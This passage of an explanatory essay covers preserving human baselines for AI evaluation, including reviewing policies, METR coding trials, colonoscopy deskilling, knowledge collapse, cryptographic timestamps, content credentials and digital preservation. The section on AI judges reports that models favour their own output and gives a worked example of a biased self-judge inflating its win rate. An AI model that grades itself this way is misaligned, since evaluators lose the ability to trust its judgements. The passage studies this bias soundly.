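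Kim and colleagues compared two conference reviewing policies, a ban on AI and a looser policy. The conference accepted 27.0% of papers under the ban and 26.5% under the looser policy, with nearly identical average scores. This doesn't show that AI can replace reviewers, because both policies told people to do the judging themselves. Average scores can also stay the same even if individual reviews become more alike.

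*Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) cites a Pangram analysis of the 2026 reviews at ICLR, another machine-learning conference. The analysis classified 43% of the reviews as wholly human, 21% as wholly AI-generated, and the rest as edited by AI to varying degrees. An edited review may still contain the reviewer's own judgement, but Velutharambath and colleagues cite *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) as evidence that even light editing by a language model can change a text's meaning.

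A third conference, AAAI, gave every paper in its main track one clearly labelled AI review, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026). This approach is more useful for anyone who later wants human judgements, because the label keeps the official AI review from being mistaken for a human one, though it doesn't stop the other reviewers from using AI.

### Programmers who didn't want to work without AI

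To measure how much AI helps people, researchers need to know how those people perform without it. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, found that this baseline was becoming harder to obtain during its trials of AI coding tools. In each trial, experienced programmers listed tasks they planned to do on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI.

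In METR's first trial, from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first, and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for the returning programmers and 4% less for the new ones, but both ranges of uncertainty included no effect.

METR considers the new figures unreliable, mainly because some programmers and tasks were missing from the data. More programmers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

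A trial can understate the benefit of AI if programmers withhold tasks that AI would speed up. Suppose a programmer has 100 tasks that each take ten hours without AI. AI halves the time for 40 of them and makes no difference to the other 60, so it saves 20% overall. If the programmer withholds half of the 40, the remaining 80 tasks take 800 hours without AI and 700 with it, a saving of only 12.5%. Random assignment can't correct this because the programmer removes the tasks beforehand.

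### Doctors after AI arrived

People who agree to work without AI may also perform differently if they are used to working with it. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to highlight possible growths. From then on, the equipment automatically switched the AI on or off depending on the date. The study compared unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with those from the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

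| Colonoscopies | Number | Share with at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

A researcher who had only the last two rows would conclude that AI raised detection by 2.9 percentage points. But AI-assisted detection was 3.1 points lower than detection in the first row, although that difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials may have exaggerated AI's benefit in this way, because the doctors in their unassisted groups were also using AI on other patients.

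But the study was observational, so something other than AI may explain the fall. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, so the patients may have differed and the doctors may have been busier. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex didn't remove the fall, but it couldn't account for unrecorded differences. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation as a possible cause. The review found no other direct evidence of doctors losing skill after using AI.

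A newer trial in Norway found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm was 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% for the six experienced doctors, and 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3% for the seven less experienced ones. For the less experienced doctors, the last rate was not significantly different from the first after adjusting for differences between patients.

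Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were switching between AI and unassisted work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI before the final measurements. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. Their trial was too small to rule out a modest lasting loss, but if any loss is temporary, evaluators could recover an unassisted baseline by giving doctors some time away from AI.

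### How shared knowledge could shrink

Work done without AI also produces knowledge that other people can use. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents an economic model of what happens when AI makes this work less worthwhile.

Each person in the model faces a decision that requires both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. Knowledge of the case is useless without the general knowledge. A person who puts in effort gets a private answer about the case and, as a by-product, adds a little to the general knowledge that everyone shares. For example, a programmer who fixes an obscure bug may post the solution for others. Other people get almost all the benefit of such contributions, so nobody takes them into account when deciding how hard to work.

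When AI answers people's questions about their own cases, they put in less effort because they already have most of what that effort would have given them. They therefore add less to the general stock of knowledge. Knowledge goes out of date as the world changes, so the stock shrinks unless people replenish it. A smaller stock makes answers about particular cases less useful, which gives people even less reason to make the effort.

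In the model, this spiral can reduce the stock to zero only if people cut their effort sharply enough when the reward for it falls. Economists call this sensitivity the elasticity of effort, ε, and it has to be above 4 for the stock to be at risk. If ε is 4, a 10% fall in the reward cuts effort by about a third (0.9⁴ = 0.66).

The number 4 comes from what happens when the stock is already small. Let X be the stock, measured by how precisely people know the general facts, and let E be what their effort adds in one period. If change in the world adds uncertainty Σ² each period, the next period's stock is given by

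1/X_next = 1/(X + E) + Σ²

A small stock of general knowledge, X, stays the same size only if effort, E, is about Σ² × X². The reward for effort depends on the chance that general knowledge is good enough to use, which is roughly proportional to √X when X is small. The effort people choose is therefore proportional to (√X)^ε, or X^(ε/2). If ε is above 4, the exponent is above 2, so as the stock shrinks, effort falls faster than the X² needed to maintain it, and the stock shrinks toward zero. If ε is below 4, people put in more effort than a small stock needs, and it recovers.

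When ε is above 4, a community that starts with plenty of knowledge can keep it as long as the AI's accuracy stays below a threshold. Above the threshold, the stock of knowledge falls to zero whatever the starting point. When ε is below 4, the stock settles at a positive level, but more accurate AI lowers that level.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026) object in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that nobody has measured ε. It probably varies between occupations, since doctors and lawyers have to protect their licences and reputations regardless of what a chatbot can do. They cite research showing that questions on Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers help one another, fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release. The decline fits the model, but some of the discussion may have moved to places researchers can't see. Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*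 that the model has no overlapping generations, so it leaves out older people who could pass on what they know.

Kallel and El Louadi also criticise the assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, citing AlphaFold's predictions of protein structures. Acemoglu and colleagues do consider a version of their model in which AI-generated data adds to general knowledge. In that version, some general knowledge remains after collapse instead of none.

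AlphaFold is a strong objection to the idea that human knowledge as a whole will vanish, but it matters less for evaluation. A protein structure predicted by AI can serve as ground truth for another AI once a laboratory has measured the protein. Without that measurement, both systems may make the same mistake. The fall in questions on Stack Overflow suggests that evaluators could also run short of human answers long before any collapse of human knowledge.

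### Replacing the human judges with AI

AI judges tend to make the same mistakes as one another, which is a problem for evaluators who might turn to them when unassisted people are hard to find. Kohli's result for nine AI judges implies an average correlation of about 0.39 between their errors, using the formula for effective numbers. If the SynthAVE estimate for 21 judges follows the same formula, the average correlation between their errors was about 0.35.

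Using AI judges from different companies may not make their judgements much more independent. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) review evidence that different model families produce increasingly similar outputs. They identify post-training, in which developers adjust a model's behaviour after it has learned from text, as the most consistent cause. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that AI reviewers of ICLR papers wrote similar reviews, with a narrower range of perspectives than human reviewers. Similar reviews can still be correct, but a conference that replaced three human reviewers with three AI reviewers would probably get fewer independent opinions.

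AI judges may also favour their own output. The models in Druck and Smith's simulations did this when choosing which web pages to cite. Choosing a page to cite differs from grading an answer, so that result can't be used to correct a benchmark score, but it is a good reason to check the grades a model gives itself.

Suppose an AI model judges 1,000 pairs of answers, each pairing one of its own with one from an equally good rival. A fair judge would pick its own answer about 500 times. If the model wrongly reverses a tenth of the rival's 500 wins, its own answers win 550 times. The evaluator sees a 55% win rate and can't tell whether the model is a biased judge or gives better answers.

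To measure an AI judge's bias, the evaluator needs people to judge a sample of the same pairs. About 400 judgements would be enough to estimate the human preference to within five percentage points. But if a fifth of those people copied the biased judge's choice, the measured human preference would move from 50% towards 51%, and the bias would look smaller than it is. Checking an AI judge therefore requires judgements from people working without AI, which the judge was supposed to replace.

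### Keeping some people free of AI

The most reliable method is to have people work under observation on computers that can't reach a chatbot. Velutharambath and colleagues recommend laboratory studies or supervised online sessions when authentic human answers are essential and other precautions aren't enough. One of their respondents preferred a small in-house group with random checks. Simpler measures, such as disabling copy and paste or showing questions as pictures, slow people down but can't stop someone with a second device. For work on open platforms, Sehgal and colleagues recommend tracking quality across many studies to find the few workers who use AI most.

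Where a ban on AI is unrealistic, evaluators can log which model each person used, for what, and when. If the log shows that an annotator settled on a rating before opening a chatbot to tidy the explanation, the evaluator can keep the rating as human judgement and set the explanation aside. The log only covers the devices it runs on, so it works best alongside supervision.

Professionals who use AI every day need longer periods without it. The Decoder reports that experts responded to the Polish study by calling for regular practice without AI. A hospital could have one group of doctors work unassisted for several months, then swap it with another. It would discard each group's results from the first few weeks, while any temporary loss of skill fades. Alternating daily, as the Polish centres did, may not give doctors enough time to readjust. Nobody yet knows how long the break from AI should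 be, since the Norwegian trial didn't measure how quickly doctors readjusted.

The hospital should assign people to the groups at random. Volunteers to work without AI wouldn't be hard to find, since 16% of the reviewers asked at ICML said they preferred the ban on language models, but such volunteers may judge differently from people who like using AI.

Unassisted work is also expensive. The METR programmer's twenty-hour task would cost $3,000 at the original rate of $150 an hour, compared with $300 for the two-hour version with AI. METR is considering higher pay with shorter, more intensive trials, or giving all participants fixed tasks so that they can't hold back tasks they would rather do with AI.

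In medicine, collecting judgements made without AI may mean worse care for some patients. A hospital needs about 860 unassisted colonoscopies to measure an adenoma detection rate of about 28% to within three percentage points either way. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If that is right, about 70 of the 860 patients would have no adenoma found without AI but at least one found with it. If AI makes no difference for experienced doctors, as in the Norwegian trial, patients lose nothing by being examined without it.

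The Polish researchers considered it ethical to assign patients to either method because both were part of routine care. That argument weakens as the evidence for AI grows, and a hospital can't justify withholding a clearly better test just to keep its baseline up to date.

For X-rays and other stored images, hospitals can avoid the problem by having unassisted doctors read old scans from patients who have already been treated. They can also ask a doctor to record an opinion on a new scan before seeing the AI's result, so the patient benefits from both. But a doctor who knows that an AI result will follow may detect less. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment on breast-cancer screening in which readers detected less when they expected AI support. Hospitals would therefore need to compare these first opinions with readings by doctors who expect no help.

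## Proving when a record was made and by whom

A hospital that asks doctors for an opinion before showing them the AI's result may later have to convince a sceptic that the opinions came first. Its database is weak evidence because staff could have changed an entry or its date. Cryptography can show that a file existed by a certain time and which organisation vouched for it, without anyone having to trust the database, but showing that a person did the thinking is much harder.

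### Hashes, signatures and timestamps

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, one of the most common, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, although such pairs must exist. A random guess has one chance in 2^256, a number with 78 digits, of matching a particular hash.

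Anyone who kept the hash can check years later whether the file has changed. But as the archivist Andrew Potter points out, a match can't establish a record's identity, completeness or provenance. If a clerk leaves half the patients out of a file before hashing it, the incomplete file will still match its hash.

A digital signature ties a hash to a person or institution. The signer's software generates a private key, which the signer keeps secret, and a matching public key, which the signer publishes. The software uses the private key and the file's hash to produce a signature that anyone can check with the public key. Only someone with the private key can produce that signature. Readers also need to know who owns the public key, which they usually learn from a certificate, a statement of ownership that another organisation has signed.

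A timestamp adds the date. In the older method, a trusted authority receives the record's hash, adds the current time and signs the two together. This can be precise to the second, but a dishonest authority, or a thief with its key, could sign a false date. The newer method puts the hash in a public ledger that many people copy, such as Bitcoin's. Computers on the Bitcoin network add a block of transactions about every ten minutes, and each block contains the hash of the one before. To change an old block, a forger would have to redo the enormous computation behind that block and every later one.

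The Bitcoin developer Peter Todd, who created the free ledger-based service OpenTimestamps, writes that the time on a block is very likely right to within two or three hours and almost certainly to within a day. That is accurate enough to date a manuscript, but the hospital would need a signing authority because it has to show that an opinion came a few minutes before the AI's result.

### One value for a million files

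An archive with a million files can combine their hashes in a Merkle tree and timestamp the single resulting value instead of timestamping each file.

Suppose an archive has four files, A, B, C and D. It hashes each file. It then joins the hashes of A and B and hashes the result, and does the same for C and D. It joins those two values and hashes them to get the root. Changing any of the four files would change the root, so the archive only has to publish and timestamp the root.

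To prove later that C was in the set, the archive supplies C, the hash of D, and the combined hash of A and B. The checker hashes C, joins the result to D's hash and hashes again, then joins that to the combined hash of A and B and hashes once more. If the final hash equals the published root, C was in the set. The checker doesn't need to see A, B or D.

Each doubling of the number of files adds only one hash to the proof. After 20 doublings there are 1,048,576 files, and the 20 hashes take up 640 bytes, about as much as 100 words of plain text.

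| Files under one root | Hashes needed to prove one file | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 64 bytes |
| 10,000 | 14 | 448 bytes |
| 1 million | 20 | 640 bytes |
| 750 million | 30 | 960 bytes |

The last row is a real case. In 2017 Todd used this method to timestamp the Internet Archive's 750 million files, as Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive* describes. Even the Internet Archive can't now alter one of those books, videos or images without the change showing. Fortunately for evaluators, the timestamps predate ChatGPT by five years.

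### What a date can settle

A timestamp proves that a file existed in exactly its current form by a certain date, and therefore that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't prove who wrote the file or that its contents are true.

A timestamp also doesn't show what else the same person stamped. In Todd's example, someone timestamps two conflicting versions of a chat log and later produces whichever is more useful. A forecaster could do the same with ten yes-or-no questions by stamping all 1,024 possible sets of answers and later revealing only the correct one. Anyone relying on a stamped prediction or diagnosis needs to know how many others its author stamped.

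A record's date is evidence of human authorship only because computers could do less when it was made. Until about 2020, no program could write a convincing article on any subject a user chose, so an article proven to have existed in 2017 was almost certainly written by a person. Some doubt remains because programs were already translating web pages and producing weather and sports reports from templates.

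If someone first timestamps a file in 2026, the timestamp can't show whether a letter in the file dates from 1944 or a language model wrote it the night before. Evidence of the earlier date has to come from somewhere else, such as the paper original, an archive's register of what it received, or a copy held by another institution.

Timestamps can't rule out test leakage either, because they show only that a text existed by a certain date, and it may be older. Adding something unpredictable to the file, such as that day's lottery numbers, shows only that the file is no older than the draw. The text itself could have been online for years before the author added the numbers.

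### Holocaust testimony and the closing window

The Global Authentic Memory Initiative (GAMI) wants archives to timestamp Holocaust testimony before AI-generated video becomes impossible to tell from real recordings. Three students at Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich (LMU) founded the non-profit in November 2025. According to LMU's *Fighting Deepfakes* (2026), the founders fear that Holocaust deniers will dismiss genuine recordings as AI fabrications once no survivors remain to contradict them.

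GAMI's system gives each file three proofs:

- **Integrity:** the archive computes the file's hash on its own premises, so the recording never has to leave.
- **Institutional provenance:** the archive signs the hash with its private key, which confirms that the file came from its holdings.
- **Existence:** GAMI places the hash in the Bitcoin ledger, which dates it.

A teacher in 2050 could check all three proofs even if GAMI had closed. But the signature would identify the archive that vouched for the recording in 2026, not the person who filmed it in 1985. If the archive had accepted a fake by mistake, the fake would have the same three proofs.

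The system is also at an early stage. In an appeal for volunteers, GAMI says it has a working proof of concept and is preparing a pilot with three to five institutions. It also says it works with the German Federal Archives and memorial sites, but LMU described those collaborations as planned in May 2026.

GAMI argues that the window for this work is narrow, and that once it closes, "retroactively establishing trust in existing material will no longer be feasible". Stamping a recording now is certainly better than stamping it later, because a file stamped in 2026 can't be the work of a 2030 video generator. Stamping also costs so little that an archive gains nothing by waiting.

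However, the claim that trust will become impossible goes too far. Text and still images can already be faked well enough that a date from now often can't show they are genuine. LMU describes fabricated pictures of camp prisoners now circulating online, so a denier in 2050 could say that a photograph timestamped in 2026 was a fake made in 2025. A 2026 timestamp helps with video only if people in 2050 agree that the generators of 2026 weren't good enough to fake it.

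Archives also have other evidence that will still be useful when generators improve. They may hold the original film, dated catalogues and copies that broadcasters made decades ago. Starling Lab's *Preserving History in the Age of AI* shows how to combine such evidence for a photograph that Christopher Morris took in Panama. The lab cryptographically linked the picture to its contact sheet, Morris's recorded account and his scanned press credentials. A forger would have to fake all of these consistently, just as a forged letter has to fit the papers archived with it.

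At least two other projects have also worked on authenticating historical holdings, although GAMI says it knows of no dedicated effort on a comparable scale. Collomosse, Bui and colleagues (2018), in *ARCHANGEL*, designed a shared ledger with the UK's National Archives for checking digital documents. Barrett (2019), in *Project Starling Uses Blockchain to Ensure We Never Forget*, reported on an initiative that the Shoah Foundation, which collects survivors' testimony, was already backing. A later talk on the website Unfinished describes Project Starling copying 55,000 video testimonies, about four petabytes, from three data centres to a network of hundreds.

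### Content credentials for new material

A camera can sign new photographs and videos as it records them. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft. Its "content credentials" are a signed list of statements about where a file came from, how people edited it and whether they used AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) dates the first consumer camera with the feature, a Leica, to October 2023.

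Credentials are optional and easy to lose. Taking a screenshot or uploading a file to most platforms removes them. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) suggests adding an invisible watermark that points to the lost credentials, but notes that valid credentials don't prove that the content is true. For example, a camera can sign a genuine photograph of a screen showing an AI image.

The standard also has security problems. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) found that an attacker could replace the timestamp on a signed picture, because nothing in the signed data refers to it. On a Google phone, they changed a photograph's recorded location without the checking software detecting the change. The phone leaves the location unprotected so that people can remove it for privacy, but this also lets a forger insert a false one.

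Checking tools can also give conflicting results. Nikon revoked a camera's certificate in November 2025 after someone used the camera to sign an AI image. Months later, one approved tool accepted the picture, another rejected it, and neither reported the revocation. Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on the system for journalism or legal evidence yet, though they consider the idea promising.

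GAMI raises the concern that, as credentials spread, people will dismiss anything without them. Dismissing new pictures that lack credentials may eventually be reasonable. Suppose half of all new pictures are fakes, and no fake has valid credentials. If 5% of the genuine pictures have credentials, a picture without them has a 49% chance of being genuine. If 95% of the genuine pictures have them, the chance falls to 5%.

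The same reasoning fails for old pictures. No camera in 1944 produced credentials, so their absence from a wartime photograph is no evidence against it, however common they become on new pictures. If people distrusted old material for lacking credentials, liars could easily discredit it. An evaluator who accepted only files with credentials from the camera would also wrongly exclude everything from before 2023, when AI contamination was lowest.

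### Guidance from the archives

Archives have begun writing their own rules for material that AI may have made or changed. The Trust in Archives Initiative's *AI Toolkit for Archives* (version 1.0, April 2026) offers practical guidance for audiovisual collections, including questions for checking authenticity, a taxonomy of AI-generated and AI-altered material, and advice on licensing and on working with technology companies. A shared taxonomy matters because a label such as "contains AI" could mean that software removed some hiss from a tape or that it generated the speaker.

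FADGI's *TCR4CAP* (2026), a draft from a group led by US federal institutions including the Library of Congress, calls material "AI-assisted" if AI helped without substantially altering the content, "AI-modified" if AI changed meaningful parts of an existing source, and "AI-generated" if AI produced all or much of it. The draft also sets out four levels of practice, which begin with planning what the archive needs to record and end with testing whether its checks work, for example by altering a file on purpose to see if anyone detects it. Archives that don't need C2PA's signatures can extend the preservation metadata they already keep.

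These definitions are more useful to archives than to evaluators. The draft classifies help with transcription as AI assistance, the mildest of the three categories, but a speech recognition test built on such a transcript could contain the AI's transcription errors. The evaluator would need the original audio and a transcript that a person made from it.

### Proof that a person wrote something new

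As with paid annotators, supervising the writer gives the best evidence that a person wrote a new text. A supervisor can sign and timestamp the text before the writer leaves the room, but nobody can supervise a historian who spends two years on a book.

Logging software is less intrusive than an invigilator but provides weaker evidence. It records every keystroke, deletion and paste with its time, so a checker can see how the text developed. People who compose at a keyboard usually leave false starts and rearranged paragraphs, whereas pasted text appears all at once. But someone can read a chatbot's answer from a phone and type it in with a few staged corrections, and a program can imitate the rhythm of typing. A log also can't show whether the writer got the idea from a chatbot beforehand.

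Keeping a full log seriously reduces the writer's privacy. The log might contain a source's name that a journalist typed and then deleted, or a remark that a doctor reconsidered and removed. It also records when a person works, and typing patterns can help identify them.

Writers can use a Merkle tree to reveal only part of a log. Suppose the software divides a ten-hour log into 600 one-minute pieces. It adds a secret random number to each piece so that nobody can test guesses about the contents against the piece's hash. It then publishes only the root of the tree. An auditor later picks 30 pieces at random, and the writer hands over those pieces with their proofs. If a tenth of the pieces contained pasted text, the auditor would have about a 96% chance of picking at least one of them (1 − 0.9^30) while seeing 5% of the log. The method can't detect text that a writer copies by hand from a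 phone.

### Why signatures age and how to renew them

Digital signatures become weaker evidence over time because certificates expire, keys get stolen, and researchers find weaknesses in the algorithms. Golaszewski and colleagues describe a picture from an Arizona government pilot that passed C2PA's checks in January 2025 but failed them a year later, even though the file hadn't changed.

A timestamp can keep a signature usable after its signing key is revoked. Todd describes someone who needs a two-year-old software package whose developer revoked the signing key six months ago, after a laptop theft. If a timestamp shows that the signature existed before the revocation, the user can still rely on the signature, because the thief didn't yet have the key.

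Archives can protect signatures from weak algorithms in the same way. Suppose an archive signs a recording in 2026 and timestamps the signature in 2027. Someone who breaks the signature algorithm in 2035 can forge signatures that look like the archive's from 2026, but can't give the forgeries a timestamp from 2027. The archive has to timestamp its signatures before the algorithm is broken, because afterwards nobody can tell a genuine signature without a timestamp from a forgery. It can then add a new timestamp whenever the method behind the latest one starts to look weak.

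Replacing a hash function takes more work, because the archive has to reread every file to compute a new hash. At one gigabyte a second, reading the Shoah Foundation's four petabytes would take about 46 days. An archive that kept the hashes but lost the files couldn't compute new ones.

Hash functions tend to fail gradually, which gives archives some warning. In 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same hash under SHA-1, an older function. Todd titled one of his posts "SHA1 Is Broken, But It's Still Good Enough for OpenTimestamps". A forger has to construct both files in such a pair together, so both exist by the time of the stamp. Backdating a new forgery is much harder, because the forger would have to match a hash that somebody else had already fixed.

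### The cryptographic findings of late 2026

AI systems are now finding some of these weaknesses. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for certain problems about lattices, the mathematical structures behind ML-DSA. Archives are likely to use ML-DSA when they replace older signatures, because NIST approved it as a signature standard to withstand quantum computers.

The algorithm doesn't break ML-DSA. A panel of cryptographers found in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that, against NIST's standards, it needs vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which were already far from feasible. Ryan explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) that the method has an advantage only when one parameter of the lattice is extremely large, and the standards set that parameter at 256,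 512 or 1,024. The panel still expects researchers to improve the attack.

A separate set of findings remains secret. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US government offices said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA told people to look for certain algorithms, and Valsorda's *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) infers from them that signatures based on 256-bit elliptic curves, which are very common, are probably weaker than cryptographers thought. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) says that Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' keys on one such curve, P-256, on 15 March 2027.

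The government hasn't confirmed Valsorda's inference. *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration* (Johnson, 2026) notes that Google didn't explain its decision. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised moving quickly to the new algorithms.

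NIST (2026) responded on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and that organisations should move to them faster. It also plans to retire older algorithms sooner. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that NIST's confidence appears to concern Anthropic's published work, and that its statement does not name any vulnerable algorithm.

For archives, the dates are safer than the signatures. The dates rely on Merkle trees and the links between Bitcoin's blocks, which depend on hash functions, and Valsorda's list of suspect algorithms contains none. If elliptic-curve signatures failed, GAMI's system could still show that a recording existed in 2026, but someone might be able to forge an archive's signature on another file. GAMI says it is still working on the move to post-quantum signatures.

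Bitcoin uses 256-bit elliptic curves to authorise payments, so a serious break in their security could drive away the people who maintain the ledger. Archives can prepare by keeping their own copy of the block headers, the 80-byte summaries that timestamps refer to. All the headers since 2009 take less than 100 megabytes.

An archive that has signed its records with a 256-bit elliptic curve can timestamp those signatures now, without waiting to learn what the AI companies found. For new records, the panel advises combining two signature schemes based on different mathematics, so that a forger has to break both, and building systems in which a failed scheme is easy to replace. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) surveys ways to do this. Using two schemes adds little work if the archive uses a Merkle tree, because it can put both signatures on the root instead of on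 each of a million files.

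## Copies, custodians and money

A timestamp can show that a file hasn't changed, but only if somebody still has the file. Digital records are lost for unrelated reasons. Disks decay and corrupt data. Staff delete the wrong folder. Attackers, some of them employees of the institution, encrypt or alter files. Publishers close their websites, and archives run out of money to replace old equipment. Extra copies are the usual protection, but how well they work depends on whether one event can destroy them all.

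### How much extra copies help

Suppose an archive keeps three copies of a collection, and each has an independent 1% chance of failing in any year. The chance that all three fail in the same year is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. If there is also a 0.1% chance each year of an event that destroys every copy at once, such as a fire in a shared building or a malicious software update, the annual risk of losing everything rises to about one in a thousand.

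| Copies | Yearly risk of total loss, independent failures only | With a 0.1% shared risk added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 91 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 909 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 999 |
| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 1,000 |

With the shared risk, a third copy barely helps and a fifth adds almost no protection. Moving one of the three copies out of reach of the shared event helps far more, cutting the risk to about 1 in 91,000.

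The table's figures also hold only if the archive notices each failure and replaces the copy before the next year begins. If nobody checks for a century, each copy has a 63% chance of failing at some point, and the chance of losing all three is about 25%. Yearly repairs reduce the chance of losing all three to 0.01% if there is no shared risk, but with the 0.1% shared risk it is almost 10%, however promptly the archive replaces failed copies.

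### How libraries compare and repair their copies

LOCKSS, short for "Lots of Copies Keep Stuff Safe", is a system that automatically finds and repairs damaged copies. Vicky Reich and David Rosenthal started it at Stanford University in 1998, when academic journals were moving from paper to the web. Libraries that cancelled a paper journal kept the issues they had already bought, but they could lose access to old issues when they cancelled an online subscription. Reich and Rosenthal wanted libraries to own copies again. They looked back on the project in their *Paul Evan Peters Award Lecture* (2025).

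Each library runs its own computer, called a LOCKSS box, which works as follows:

1. The box looks for a statement of permission on the publisher's website, then downloads the journals that the library subscribes to.
2. It keeps those pages permanently and supplies them to readers when the publisher's site can't.
3. Boxes at different libraries that hold the same journal compare their versions by polling one another.
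4. A box whose version loses the vote replaces it with a good copy from another library.

If seven libraries hold an article and a failing disk garbles a table in one copy, a comparison shows that it differs from the other six, and the damaged copy is repaired to match them. Nobody has to open the article to find the damage, which matters because people rarely look at archived pages.

The vote is good evidence because each library collected the article directly from the publisher. A majority of medieval manuscripts could be wrong because they all descended from one faulty copy. LOCKSS has the same weakness if the publisher changes an article before any library collects it, since all the boxes will then agree on the changed version. An attacker who altered most of the copies would also win the vote, and the repairs would spread the alteration. After such an attack, a timestamped hash from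 the day of collection could show that the only library with a different copy has the original.

Comparing web pages is harder than comparing files on a disk. Publishers add download counts, advertisements and watermarks, so two intact copies of the same article may differ. The LOCKSS team had to filter these out before each comparison and keep the filters up to date. An archive that requires matching hashes from several libraries would also have to filter the pages.

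Reich and Rosenthal had hoped that several groups would write their own versions of the software, so that a flaw in one would not affect the others. In practice, Stanford did most of the programming, and the boxes all ran much the same code. Reich and Rosenthal say nearly all digital preservation systems share this weakness, since most run on similar processors and the same operating system, Linux. Keeping boxes on different continents protects them from a single fire, but a bad update could still affect them all.

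The founders of LOCKSS consider insiders the biggest threat. In early 2025, critical US government databases disappeared or changed after a new administration took office. When the government published on paper, it sent documents to more than 1,000 libraries and had to ask each library to return or destroy its copy if it wanted to withdraw one, so any withdrawal was public. Since 2008, a group of libraries has used LOCKSS to recreate that protection for online documents. The founders advise scattering copies so that it is easy to find some of them but hard to find them all, much as Korean officials did when they moved the royal annals to the mountains.

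Rosenthal is sceptical of proposals to store data for centuries in glass or DNA. The only complete DNA drive he knows of cost about $10,000 and took 21 hours to write and read back five bytes. Even a perfect medium would prevent only decay, because a thief could still steal a glass disc or an employee could throw it away. Archives would still need to keep and pay for several copies.

Money was hard to find. Reich says librarians spend their scarce funds on current readers before future ones. The large journal publishers never accepted the open LOCKSS network, but they agreed to pay for a closed one, CLOCKSS, which they govern jointly with libraries. CLOCKSS keeps identical copies at eleven libraries in six countries and opens them to readers only when the material is no longer available elsewhere. Publishers provide 70% of its income.

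CLOCKSS showed its value after *Heterocycles*, a chemistry journal founded in 1973, stopped publishing in 2023. The journal also disappeared from its publisher's website, so even subscribers lost access. In June 2024 the University of Edinburgh and Stanford put all 106 volumes online for anyone to read.

### The fire in Daejeon

In September 2025 a fire at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon destroyed 96 computer systems, and staff shut down another 551 to protect them from the heat, according to BEST Magazine, a battery-industry publication. A state audit a year later put the total at 709, Kim Hae-sol (2026) reported in the Herald Business newspaper.

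Of the 96 destroyed systems, 95 had backups. The exception was the G-Drive, where each civil servant could store up to 30 gigabytes of work documents. It held 858 terabytes. Asia Business Daily's *We Will Accelerate Recovery* reported on 2 October that the government considered the drive difficult to recover because it had no backup. The paper also reported that about 191,000 civil servants at 74 agencies had lost the files they kept there.

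Backing up the G-Drive was probably possible, though its size would have made it expensive and inconvenient. A ministry source said the drive was too large to back up, but the Shoah Foundation's video testimonies take up nearly five times as much space and exist in several data centres. Copying the drive's 858 terabytes at one gigabyte a second would take about ten days. Asia Business Daily adds that the drive used slow storage, which would have made the first copy take longer, but later backups need to include only what has changed.

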